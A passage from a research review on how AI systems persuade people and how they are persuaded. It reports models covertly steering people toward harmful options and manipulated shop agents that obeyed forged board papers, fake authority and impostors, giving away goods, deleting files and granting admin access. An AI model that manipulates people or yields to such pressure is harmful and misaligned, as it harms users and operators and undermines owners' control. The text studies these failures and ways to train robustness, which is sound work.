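Neither of these experiments could show whether people ended up further from the truth. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A fact-check classed about nine in ten of the theories as false. A model then argued for or against the theory, and participants rated their belief in it from 0 to 100 before and after.

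| Model | Change when arguing for the theory | Change when arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

On average, then, arguing for the truth gave the persuader no consistent advantage, but it did produce more of the largest changes. In the first experiment, 16% of participants moved by 40 points or more when the model argued against the theory, compared with 7% when the model argued for it.

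Unlike the models in the table, GPT-5.2 usually argued against a theory when told to promote it, and belief fell by 14 points. Telling GPT-4o to be accurate worked partly because that model also abandoned its assignment, in 15% of conversations. In the rest, it could still mislead by selecting true facts and leaving out their context, and checking each claim separately would not reveal this.

For ethical reasons, the researchers corrected the false claims immediately afterwards, and belief fell below its starting level. We therefore don't know how long the false beliefs would have lasted without a correction. Participants were also more careful in public than in private. Arguments against a theory greatly reduced their willingness to share a post supporting it, while arguments for it increased that willingness only a little, if at all.

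### Advisers with hidden aims

A change of belief may not change what someone does, so other researchers have recorded choices. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 participants hypothetical problems about purchases or emotional difficulties, each with one good option and three harmful ones. Some participants consulted an AI adviser meant to help them, and others consulted one secretly instructed to steer them towards a harmful option.

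With the manipulative adviser, participants switched to a harmful option in about 61% of financial cases and 42% of emotional ones. With the helpful adviser, they did so in 28% or 36% of financial cases (the paper gives both figures) and 13% of emotional ones. Giving the manipulative adviser established psychological tactics barely changed these rates, so the hidden goal alone was enough to sway participants. Most participants rated the manipulative advisers as helpful. This trial comes close to measuring harmful persuasion because the researchers decided in advance which options were harmful, although nobody stood to lose real money.

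*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger set of experiments by Google DeepMind, in which 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. Some discussed it with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a covert goal, and the rest read cards slanted the same way. The outcomes included whether people staked part of a bonus on the chosen investment. The model generally moved people more than the cards did on policy and finance. The results on health were mixed, and the cards worked better in one comparison.

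When the model was instructed to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, 30% of its replies in the policy conversations contained one, compared with 9% when it was given only the goal. Yet the two versions influenced people about equally, so a developer who counts tactics in transcripts could misjudge how much influence a model has. The experiment can't show how many people decided badly, because it measured movement towards the model's goal and both investments were defensible choices.

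The tests in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* are closer to those on models, because every question had a correct answer. Students discussed five reasoning puzzles with an AI adviser, which argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four. Students who learned the correct answer after each conversation then followed the reliable adviser 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, which the researchers treat as no real difference. Students could not tell how reliable the adviser was from its arguments alone. Those working without an adviser were right only about half the time, so students had little knowledge to check its arguments against.

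In *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, Walsh describes *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, a study of 72 management consultants who used GPT-4 to choose which of a fictional company's clothing brands to invest in. GPT-4 supplied more supporting figures when the consultants asked it to justify its answer. When they pressed further, it apologised and flattered them but kept its conclusion.

The consultants mostly questioned the model rather than proposing another answer, which may explain why it responded with more persuasion instead of sycophancy. Llama also usually kept its answer when Basta and colleagues' simulated user only asked it to double-check. Walsh does not report how many consultants ended up with a worse recommendation, so the study shows that questioning a model can lead to more persuasion, but not how often that persuasion does harm.

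### People as judges of AI debates

Researchers compare judged debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. A person judging a consultancy has to find the flaws in the model's case alone, while in a debate a second model has a reason to point them out.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that early experiments by Michael and colleagues in 2023 and Khan and colleagues in 2024 found judges more accurate with two debaters than with a consultant. *Confirmation bias* (2025) adds that in one comparison from 2024, judges became less accurate with stronger consultants because they agreed with them more often. In these experiments the judge needed the debaters, who could usually read a text that the judge could not. When judges had the same information as the debaters, later work found that debate had no consistent advantage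 over letting the judge answer directly.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 68 people judged claims about COVID-19. Half of them were sceptical of the scientific consensus on the disease. Participants questioned either one GPT-4o consultant or two GPT-4o debaters over three rounds. Their accuracy rose from 63% to 70% with debate and fell from 61% to 60% with consultancy.

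Debate did better than consultancy because judges gave up only 15% of their right answers after a debate, compared with 31% after a consultancy. They corrected about 45% of their wrong answers in both cases. Debate therefore protected sound judgements without making people harder to correct, which is what persuasion robustness requires. Its advantage was large for judges who accepted the mainstream view, but for sceptics it was too small to be certain of.

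Much depends on how bad the single adviser is. Judges in this experiment finished with the right answer 84% of the time when the consultant was right and 37% of the time when it was wrong. If a consultant is right with probability *r*, and judges respond to it in the same way, their accuracy is

$$0.84r + 0.37(1-r)$$

When *r* is above about 0.7, this exceeds the 70% they reached with debate. On these figures, people would do better with a reliable adviser than with a debate, and debate is worth having when the adviser might be wrong or dishonest more than about three times in ten.

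A newer trial, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), is less conclusive. Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known scientific developments before 507 people in all. Accuracy rose from 41% to 58% among people who read a debate and fell from 51% to 49% among those who consulted a single adviser. But the debate group started well below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of its gain may be regression to the mean. With around a hundred people in each condition, the nine-point gap between the final scores could also be due to chance.

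When small groups of human judges voted after reading a debate, the group's accuracy rose from 43% to 62.5%. Discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy further. Choi and colleagues' model of debating agents predicts the same pattern, because people who discuss a question no longer vote independently.

In an early test, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) found in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* that the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points as the debaters became better at winning, even though training them to win could have made the judge's task harder. Training single consultants to persuade brought no such gain. The researchers used a judge model that they had trained on people's past verdicts, so people might respond differently.

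All of this assumes that a judge can tell the better argument from the more impressive one. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2026) measured the two separately using PERSUASIO, a platform on which 13 students and nine versions of three language models held 192 debates on British politics. Under its formal rules, a debater loses by conceding the opponent's opening claim or withdrawing their own. More than 3,000 other people read excerpts from the debates and chose the more persuasive speaker.

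The models took the top nine places in the ranking by how persuasive readers found the debaters. Under the formal rules, students took five of the top ten places, including first, and the version of GPT-4o that readers found most persuasive came thirteenth. The two rankings ordered 38% of the pairs of debaters differently, whereas unrelated rankings would differ on about half.

The formal results measure the quality of argument imperfectly, because each model decided whether it had conceded. A model that did not concede when it had lost would have ranked higher. The readers also did not change their own minds about anything. The experiment still gives a reason not to judge a debate by how convincing each side sounds.

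### Comparing people with models

Some of these measures have close counterparts in the tests on models. Ratings of agreement before and after a conversation resemble the scores in *Persuade Me if You Can*. Rahman and colleagues count right answers lost and wrong answers corrected, which matches Qu and colleagues' measures of harmful and beneficial revision. Persistence over months has no counterpart, because a model usually starts each conversation without memory of the last.

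None of the persuasion experiments on people reports *d′* and *c*. Many concern opinions, which have no right answers to count. Others ask each participant too few questions to estimate that person's rates. For this reason, *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which proposes both measures for scoring people who check AI-assisted work, recommends combining several tasks.

The closest existing study is about advice rather than argument. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) used signal detection theory to analyse over 41,000 decisions in fields such as medical diagnosis and the detection of fake videos. People saw an AI system's recommendation, usually without its reasons. The rates reported in this study and by Rahman and colleagues are enough to calculate approximate values for people and compare them with those for models.

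| Target | Conceded to a right adviser | Conceded to a wrong adviser | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People shown a recommendation (Berger and colleagues) | 34% | 20% | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| People questioning a consultant (Rahman and colleagues) | 75% | 51% | 0.6 | −0.3 |
| GPT-4o, professional knowledge | 85% | 51% | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna Pro, user claiming authority | 56% | 5% | 1.7 | 0.7 |

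People were worse than either model at telling good advice from bad, though the questions differed so much that the comparison is only rough. The consultancy figure may even overstate how well people did, because judges also corrected 19% of their wrong answers when the consultant had agreed with those answers. Some of the corrections therefore probably came from thinking again rather than from recognising a good argument.

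The two groups differed more in bias than in sensitivity. People who saw only a recommendation mostly kept their own view, while those who talked to a consultant mostly deferred to the consultant. Different tasks may explain part of this, but a conversation also lets the adviser answer doubts. The students in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* likewise conceded more after a conversation than after a one-line hint.

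People can also make mistakes by being too reluctant to accept advice. When people and the AI disagreed in Berger and colleagues' data, the AI was right about 62% of the time. People's final answers were right in only about 52% of those cases, so they would have done better by always accepting its recommendation. Berger and colleagues propose that the person and the AI decide separately and that a second person settle any disagreement. This was 4.5 percentage points more accurate overall, but only because the AI was usually right. The method would be a poor defence against a system that was trying to mislead, because the second person sided against the AI only 47% of the time when it was wrong, whereas people who had seen its advice rejected it 80% of the time.

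### The objection from paternalism

The criterion concerns whether people make worse decisions, not whether they change their minds. Someone who comes to favour or oppose basic income after a conversation has not failed, but a person-AI pair would fail if the person ignored every good correction. A limit on how far AI may move opinion would be open to the strong objection that it treats adults like children, when they are entitled to hear arguments and change their minds. Such a limit would also rule out the conversations that talked people out of conspiracy theories along with the ones that talked people into them.

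That reply depends on who decides what counts as worse. Akbulut and colleagues treat an outcome as harmful when it goes against the person's own interests, which is a better standard than the developer's opinion. If an adviser talks a cautious saver into a risky fund, the saver has decided badly by their own standards, but someone who enjoys the gamble may not have. The standard gives less guidance when people don't know what they want, or when the conversation changes it.

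Akbulut and colleagues also argue that manipulation wrongs people by bypassing their reasoning, even if it frightens them into a choice that is good for them. The criterion does not cover this harm.

The safeguards need not restrict what people hear. When GPT-5.2 refused to promote conspiracy theories, it disobeyed an instruction that the participants couldn't see, so it denied them nothing they had asked for. Refusing a user who openly asks for the best case for a doubtful theory would be more paternalistic. A system can instead give that user the arguments and make clear that they are one-sided.

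## Deployed systems and developers' safety tests

In most of these experiments, researchers told the persuader what to argue for. Customers and colleagues also try to talk deployed AI agents into bad decisions, and some of the companies running those agents have published detailed accounts of what happened.

### A shop run by a model

In 2025, for the first phase of Project Vend, Anthropic, with help from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over the messaging service Slack. The customers were Anthropic employees, who immediately tried to make it misbehave.

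Claudius could set its own prices, and customers talked it into providing numerous discount codes and lowering prices it had already quoted. It gave some goods away, including a tungsten cube, and sold other metal cubes for less than they had cost. But it resisted jailbreaks, refusing orders for sensitive items and requests for help in making harmful substances.

Claudius also handled good advice badly. One employee questioned the point of a staff discount when nearly all the customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced a plan to eliminate discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. When a customer pointed out that it was charging $3 for Coke Zero next to a fridge where employees could get the same drink free, Claudius changed nothing. It may have resumed the discounts because of poor memory rather than poor judgement, since Anthropic lists memory among the agent's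 main difficulties.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase that used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. Claudius could now see what each item had cost and had a manager, a second agent called Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80%, the number of free items halved, and loss-making weeks largely stopped.

The manager, Seymour, probably deserves little of the credit. It denied over a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many, or 89% of the total. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which cost the shop the whole price instead of part of it. Anthropic points out that both agents ran on the same model and shared many of its blind spots. We can't tell from the approval rate what share of unjustified requests Seymour denied, because some of the requests may have been justified.

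Anthropic found it more useful to make Claudius follow procedures, such as checking prices and delivery times before making an offer. Better prompts also reduced unwise discounts. But employees had begun to tire of asking for deals, so part of the improvement may have come from weaker pressure on Claudius.

Unsupported claims still misled the agent. During a vote on the manager's name, an employee told Claudius that everyone in their part of the company had backed one option. Claudius believed this without evidence and then announced that a member of staff was now the chief executive. The project's overseers had to restore Seymour to the job. The agents could also respond to sound corrections. Both were ready to agree a price for onions months in advance, but Seymour cancelled the plan after an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

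By August 2025, Andon Labs had installed seven vending machines at AI and related companies, with more than 500 users in all. According to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), people at each site tried to fool or jailbreak the agents several times on most days. In the costliest example, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 was selling everything for $1 as a promotion, including $50 of store credit. When a customer offered $1,000 for credit, the agent first proposed $1,000 of credit. The customer told it to apply the promotional rate, and it agreed to $50,000. It then let him pay the $1,000 out of that credit.

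Andon Labs puts the promotion's loss at $49,000, but most of it existed only on paper. After someone questioned whether the promotion was financially viable, the agent asked Andon Labs for guidance and then cancelled orders. Andon Labs has also found that reminding its agents to make a profit helps counter exploitative requests. An agent that gives way to customers, and then to anyone who warns it about them, is easy to correct but needs continual correction.

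In another case, a customer who pretended to have a $1 million budget persuaded an agent to write to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology about licensing algorithms. A human reviewer blocked the email. Andon Labs' staff can monitor almost every customer conversation by hand only because the network is small. The company's automated monitors read short stretches of messages and often can't verify an agent's statements.

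### The newsroom trial

In November 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs put a similar machine in the newsroom of the Wall Street Journal. The newspaper's Joanna Stern described the results in an article that To Vima republished. According to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*, Claudius started with $1,000 and could place orders of up to $80 each.

The first version, again based on Claude Sonnet 3.7, followed its rules while only a few people could talk to it, but its resistance weakened once nearly 70 journalists had access. One reporter spent more than 140 messages convincing it that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it declared a free-for-all meant to last a day. A colleague then cited a company rule that didn't exist, and Claudius cut every price to zero. It also approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5, evidently despite the spending limit, since the console costs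 several times $80. It gave the console away, along with a live fish and several bottles of wine it had also approved buying. The shop ended up more than $1,000 in the red, even though the newspaper returned the console.

After a week, a new version took over, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the model and Seymour Cash as the manager. It rejected price cuts for a while. The reporter who had invented the Soviet history then supplied forged company papers, in which a board suspended Seymour's powers and halted all for-profit sales. Claudius told Seymour, the two agents discussed it, and Seymour accepted the board's decision, which made everything free again.

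The reporter only had to convince Seymour that a higher authority had ordered free snacks, not that they were good business. Even a convincing forgery would have failed if changes to the shop's basic rules had been accepted only from the project's overseers, through a channel customers couldn't use.

Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested instead that the long conversations may have filled the model's context and made it lose track of its goals. Anthropic's Logan Graham added that the model had fewer guardrails than the versions sold to customers. Both explanations are plausible, but the trial could not test either.

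The second collapse may not have happened because the two agents talked each other into it. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) warn in *SoK*, a review of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, that a failure in such a system doesn't prove that interaction caused it. To find out, researchers have to remove the interaction and see whether the failure remains. The newsroom provides a rough comparison, since the first Claudius had no manager and gave everything away too. The manager therefore looks more like a safeguard that failed than the cause of the problem, though the change of model makes this uncertain.

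Agents managed by other agents have since run larger businesses. By June 2026, Andon Labs was running a shop and a café in which a lead agent directed other agents that handled purchasing and customers, according to Fortune (2026). The shop's agent hired two full-time workers. Andon Labs formally employs them and guarantees their pay, which limits the harm if someone talks the agent into a bad decision about them.

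### Customer service and networks of agents

Ordinary customers try this too. Hinojosa's *The Bot Gave Away the Store* describes a small British business whose chatbot gave a customer an 80% discount in early 2026. The customer placed an order worth thousands of pounds, which the business cancelled. According to the owner, the customer had talked for about an hour to the chatbot, which was only meant to answer questions outside working hours. The story comes from a social media post, so its details are uncertain.

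In an older, better-known case from 2023, a car dealer's chatbot agreed to sell a new Chevrolet Tahoe for $1 after the user told it to agree with everything he said. This was closer to prompt injection than to persuasion. The dealer added a guardrail, but The Decoder reports that users could get around it by impersonating a well-known executive. The dealer's chat was later offline.

When a business cancels such a deal, the customer bears the cost, which courts may not always allow. Hinojosa cites a Canadian case in which a tribunal held Air Canada liable after its chatbot misinformed a passenger about discounted fares for bereaved travellers. Nobody had manipulated the chatbot, but a company that must honour what its chatbot tells customers has more to lose if customers can persuade the chatbot to make a promise.

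*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with much broader powers. Six agents had email accounts, lasting memory and control of their own virtual computers, and twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make the agents fail. The test took place in a live laboratory rather than a business, but the researchers could choose their own approach and the agents' actions had real effects on the system.

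One agent, Ash, had publicly named six researchers without their consent. When one of them complained, Ash offered to remove the name, which was a proportionate remedy. Under continued pressure, it deleted all the researchers' details from its memory files, agreed to leave the server and stopped answering people outside the dispute. It refused to reveal its main memory file in full, and it first offered to delete that file but then refused. After more than an hour, its owner told it to stay, and it complied at once.

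The complaint was justified, so there was no false claim for Ash to detect. Ash's mistake was to treat each new demand as a fair measure of what it owed. Experiments that define harmful persuasion as arguing for a wrong answer don't capture this kind of failure, in which good reasons for a small concession lead a system to make a large one.

An impostor can exploit an agent's obedience to its owner. In another test, someone posing as the owner failed to fool Ash in a channel where it had already become suspicious. The impostor then opened a new private channel, where Ash had no record of the earlier exchange, and got it to delete its files and hand over administrative access. Cai's experiment suggests the same danger. Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's permanent user ID in the agent's instructions, but this would protect the agent on only one platform.

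Agents also encounter manipulation from one another. Moltbook, a social network restricted to AI agents, registered 2.6 million of them in its first weeks. *When Agents Talk* (2026), an analysis of more than 228,000 of its posts, found adversarial content in mainstream communities where agents exchange tools and instructions, so agents come across it in routine use. The analysis doesn't establish how many agents acted on it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that during a security evaluation in July 2026, an agent went ahead with an action it had judged unauthorised after another agent declared it approved.

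### Why the cases don't give a rate

A single case is enough to prove that a weakness exists outside controlled experiments, but even many cases can't tell us how common it is. Suppose people make *N* attempts to manipulate agents, a share *s* of them succeed, and a share *r* of the successes become public. The expected number of published cases is

$$N \times s \times r$$

Ten publicly known cases of agents being manipulated could come from 100 attempts, if a fifth succeed and half of those become public. They could also come from 100,000 attempts, if one in a thousand succeeds and a tenth of those become public. The success rate in the first example is 200 times as high.

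The published cases are also unlikely to be typical. Anthropic and Andon Labs were looking for failures, and the journalists wanted a story. A fraudster who has profited from an agent has reason to keep quiet, and the agent's operator may never notice. Records compiled from press reports have the same gaps. The AI Incident Database based its entry for the newsroom trial on a single article and used the publication date as the incident date, because the article did not say exactly when the harm began.

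Failed attempts are even less likely to become public, but Shapira and colleagues also describe some that the agents resisted. In one case, agents recognised an attempt at manipulation and rejected it. In another, one agent warned a second that a researcher was manipulating it, and the two agreed on a safety policy.

The cases suggest that controlled experiments should allow longer conversations and a wider range of tactics. Smith and colleagues limited their reviewers to at most eight messages with the persuader, whereas the journalist who rewrote Claudius's history sent more than 140. Real persuaders also forged documents, exploited genuine mistakes and returned under another name. Most losses were small or reversible because the operators had put little at stake. An agent with the same weaknesses and control of a company's bank account could do much more damage.

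### Rules and tests for AI as a persuader

Developers can test whether a model will manipulate others or is itself vulnerable to manipulation. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Attempt to Persuade Eval, which tests how willing a model is to persuade people of harmful things.

The test covers 600 topics, from harmless facts and opinions to conspiracy theories and calls for serious violence. The researchers instruct the tested model to persuade a simulated user who starts out firmly opposed, and another model judges whether each message is an attempt to persuade. They don't score whether the user changes their mind, because researchers can't ethically try to talk real people into violence and because an argument that fails on one listener may work on another.

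All the models complied when asked to persuade a user on harmless topics. On the most harmful ones, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro tried in about 30% of cases, while o3, o4-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku refused almost every time. GPT-4o tried to persuade the user on 59 of 100 harmful topics, but refused every time the researchers asked for direct help with the same acts. Its safety training evidently covered requests to assist with a crime much better than requests to advocate one. After the researchers retrained GPT-4o to remove its safeguards, its refusal rates on five kinds of serious harm fell from 9–39% to 2% or less.

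The results depend on one model's judgement of what counts as an attempt, but that judgement is fairly reliable. It matched the majority view of three human raters for 84% of the messages they checked. When four other models were used as judges instead, GPT-4o's rate of attempts on the harmful topics stayed between 56% and 65%.

These models are now more than a year old, and at least one developer has responded. Kowal and colleagues write in *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (2025) that they told Google about their findings, and that a later version of Gemini 2.5 was over 50 percentage points less willing to argue for extreme acts. A drop that large can't start from 30%, so the comparison must be with an earlier, more willing version.

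Kowal and colleagues also note that the harmful replies broke Google's, OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies, so all three companies already had rules about what their models should argue for. They also tested their models' persuasive skill. Anthropic had people judge how persuasive its models' arguments were, and OpenAI ran a similar test using arguments from an online debating forum. In two other OpenAI tests, one model tries to get another to donate money or say a particular word.

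AI companies' frameworks for dangerous capabilities have treated persuasion differently. In April 2025, OpenAI removed it from the risks tracked under its Preparedness Framework and left it to other policies. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework that September.

European law also restricts how AI may persuade people. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, lists harmful manipulation among the risks that developers of the most advanced models should assess. The Act's ban protects people, so it would not apply to a customer who manipulates a shop's AI agent.

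None of this establishes persuasion robustness. A model could refuse every request to argue for something harmful and still believe a forged board resolution.

### Tests of AI as a target

Some existing rules and tests cover attempts to influence the AI system itself. As adopted, the AI Act requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised outsiders to alter their behaviour by exploiting vulnerabilities. Those attempts could include persuasion, but this is a security requirement and doesn't measure whether a system accepts sound corrections. OpenAI's published failure rates for prompt injection don't measure this either, so an agent that ignored everything it read would do well.

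In OpenAI's donation test, one model tries to persuade another to donate, and the persuader is scored. Scoring the target instead would make the test much like Sakhawat and Sadab's game, which rewards refusing every request.

Andon Labs comes closer with Vending-Bench 2, a simulated business that draws on the company's experience with real vending machines. Futurism reports that some of the simulated suppliers are dishonest or try to exploit the agent, while trustworthy ones can go out of business. The agent needs stock to sell, so it can't succeed by refusing to deal with any supplier. But its final profit also depends on pricing and planning, so the score doesn't separately measure how well it judges what suppliers tell it.

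A shop could test that judgement more directly by pairing each unjustified request with a justified one. One customer might ask for a refund on an item that never arrived, while another asks for a refund on an item that the records show they collected. The shares of requests granted in the two groups would be *H* and *F*, from which the shop could calculate the agent's sensitivity and bias. With such pairs, we could learn something about Seymour Cash's judgement from its hundreds of approvals.

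After the July incident, OpenAI acknowledged that its agents weren't discerning enough about whom they worked with. It said it was building training environments to teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions, and others to teach them to keep to their original task when they meet persuasive peers. This training targets part of what the criterion demands. Whether it improves judgement will depend on what else the environments contain. If every peer in them is a bad influence, a model can score perfectly by ignoring all of its peers. Robinson and colleagues, whose experiments responded to the same incident, avoided this problem by including an honest adviser whose advice was worth following.

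## Experiments on making systems harder to mislead

A remedy can reduce harmful concessions just by making the target more reluctant to concede to anyone, so a drop in harmful concessions doesn't prove that the remedy works. A good remedy lowers the rate of concessions to persuaders who are wrong (*F*) without lowering the rate of concessions to those who are right (*H*), which raises the target's sensitivity (*d′*). Researchers have tried to achieve this by retraining the target, changing its instructions or redesigning the system around it.

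### Training a model to resist and to accept

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues introduced persuasion-balanced training in 2024. The training data come from conversations between two small models about trivia questions with known answers. Both models first answered alone, because otherwise the second usually adopted the first one's answer. They then took turns, writing several alternative replies at each turn. The model acting as persuader appealed to logic, emotion or its own credibility, while the target had instructions to be either accepting or resistant. Each reply started a new branch, so one question produced a tree of possible conversations. A branch ended after four turns, or earlier if the models agreed.

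The researchers then scored every reply *y* in the tree:

$$s(y) = \text{correct}(y) + \sum_{y'} s(y')$$

A reply earns one point if its answer is right, plus the scores of all the replies that directly follow it. In one conversation, a model's reply still gave Shirley Bassey as the answer after the other model had proposed Paul McCartney. The reply scored well because it was right and led to two more right answers.

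When two alternative replies to the same message gave different answers, the researchers made them a training pair, with the higher-scoring reply as the preferred one and the other as the rejected one. Some pairs trained the model to keep a right answer, and others trained it to give up a wrong one. The first kind was more common, so the researchers discarded enough of those pairs to balance the two.

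They first trained the model to imitate the preferred replies, then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard method of learning from such pairs. For each pair, DPO adjusts the model to reduce

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+ \mid h)}{\pi_0(y^+ \mid h)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^- \mid h)}{\pi_0(y^- \mid h)}\right]\right)$$

Here *h* is the conversation so far, *y*⁺ is the preferred reply and *y*⁻ is the rejected one. π is the probability that the model now gives a reply, and π₀ is the probability that it gave that reply before this stage of training. The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a fixed setting that limits how much training changes the model. The quantity falls as the preferred reply becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. The formula doesn't measure whether a reply is true, so whether the model learns judgement or stubbornness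 depends on the choice of pairs.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues tested this by also training models on only one kind of pair. The test questions came from new conversations, half calling for resistance and half for acceptance. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-70B.

| Training | Right answers kept | Wrong answers corrected | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 62% | 58% |
| Acceptance only | 42% | 66% | 54% |
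| Resistance only | 51% | 14% | 32% |
| Balanced | 80% | 69% | 75% |

Balanced training improved both rates. If we count every lost answer as a concession, the model's sensitivity rose from 0.4 to 1.3, and the smaller Llama-3.1-8B's rose from −0.4 to 0.6. The result was less clear for Mistral-7B, which kept 53% of its right answers, up from 25%, but corrected 59% of its wrong ones, down from 66%. That drop is about as large as the variation between training runs.

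Training on resistance alone overcorrects because a model can satisfy every training pair by always disagreeing, without evaluating the argument. The two smaller models trained this way kept at least twice as many right answers as before, but corrected only about a third as many wrong ones. The 70B model kept no more right answers than before, and in some training runs it refused to answer questions at all.

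A test of resistance alone would have ranked the model trained only on resistance first, even though it corrected the fewest errors. On a separate set of persuasive misinformation, the untrained 70B model adopted the false claim 61% of the time, compared with 23% after balanced training and 15% after training on resistance alone.

The balanced model seems to have learned to compare how plausible it finds the two answers. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues could predict with 96% accuracy whether the 8B version would switch, using only the probabilities it gave to its own answer and to the alternative. How confident either party sounded made no significant difference. Such a rule works well when the model partly knows the right answer, but it should work less well when the model shares the persuader's misconception or when the truth is surprising.

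Balanced training also helped in discussions between a strong and a weak model. Without it, the result depended on which model spoke first, because that model was the first to receive the other's arguments. On commonsense questions, a team of the 70B and 8B models reached 78.5% accuracy when the weak model started and 73.2% when the strong one did. Balanced training of the 70B model reduced this gap from 5.3 points to 0.8.

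### Extending the method to safety questions

Tan and colleagues applied the same idea to their questions on professional knowledge and safety, in a method they call Holistic DPO. They started with conversations between Llama-3.1-8B and their scripted persuader. For each of the persuader's messages, GPT-4o-mini wrote an ideal reply that rebutted the message if it was misleading and accepted it if it was corrective.

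Each message produced two training pairs. One trained Llama to prefer the ideal reply over its own, and the other trained it to prefer the right answer when the question came up again. Extra pairs rewarded right answers given before any persuasion. The researchers also trained a version without the pairs for corrective messages, and prompted the untrained model to be cautious but accept correct information.

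| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Knowledge: right answers given up | Knowledge: wrong answers corrected | *d′* | Safety: right answers given up | Safety: wrong answers corrected | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 97% | 99% | 0.4 | 94% | 72% | −1.0 |
| Cautious prompt | 95% | 99% | 0.6 | 81% | 87% | 0.3 |
| Resistance only | 7% | 14% | 0.4 | 1% | 1% | 0.2 |
| Holistic DPO | 74% | 89% | 0.6 | 14% | 70% | 1.6 |

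On the knowledge questions, training the model only to resist persuasion changed its bias from −2.0 to 1.3 but left its sensitivity at 0.4. It went from agreeing with almost everyone to agreeing with almost no one, and was no better at telling who was right. More of this training data made it even harder to mislead or correct.

Holistic DPO worked well on the safety questions, where Llama gave up far fewer right answers and accepted almost as many corrections as before. It helped much less on the knowledge questions, where Llama still gave up about three quarters of its right answers and accepted fewer corrections than before.

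One likely reason is that a few hundred training examples can teach a model to recognise a safe option but not to know law or medicine. Llama's accuracy before any persuasion supports this explanation, since training raised it from 72% to 89% on safety but left it at about 37% on knowledge. The improvement on safety left only about 50 test questions that the model initially got wrong, so the 70% correction rate there is imprecise.

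The test questions were new to the model, but the same procedure produced the persuasive messages for both training and testing. The results therefore don't show how well the model would resist a persuader with a different style.

### Training against an insider

Ju and colleagues also used their trained insider to make the honest agents in its debates more robust. They collected the situations in which the insider had pressured an agent, then sampled several new replies to each from the agent's model. They labelled a reply "consistent" if its answer matched the same agent's answer at the same point in a debate without the insider, and "swayed" if it didn't. They then used DPO to train the model to favour consistent replies.

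This training raised the agents' accuracy under attack from 25% to 69%, nearly their accuracy without an attack. It also protected them against an insider not used in their training, the single-target persuader trained by Bozdag, Acikgoz, Tur and Hakkani-Tür. Under that attack, the trained agents were 68% accurate, compared with 43% for untrained agents.

The method has a practical advantage over balanced training because nobody has to supply the right answers. But the answer an agent gives without pressure isn't always right, so some of the preferred replies defended a mistake. If the insider's pressure led an agent from a wrong answer to the right one, the method would have labelled the new reply as swayed.

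It is uncertain whether this training also makes agents reject sound corrections. It has the same weakness as training on resistance alone, because the insider always argued for a wrong answer, so ignoring it was always safe. But the agents' answers without an attack included any changes they had made after reading honest peers, so the training didn't reward ignoring everyone. Accuracy without an attack rose from 69% to 71%, which suggests that the agents lost little by becoming more resistant.

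That figure is at best an indirect test of openness, since debate among honest agents often changes average accuracy very little. A better test would replace the insider with an agent that is right when the other three are wrong, and count how often those three accept its correction. A group that had learned to ignore a persistent dissenter would fail this test, even if it did well in every debate with an insider.

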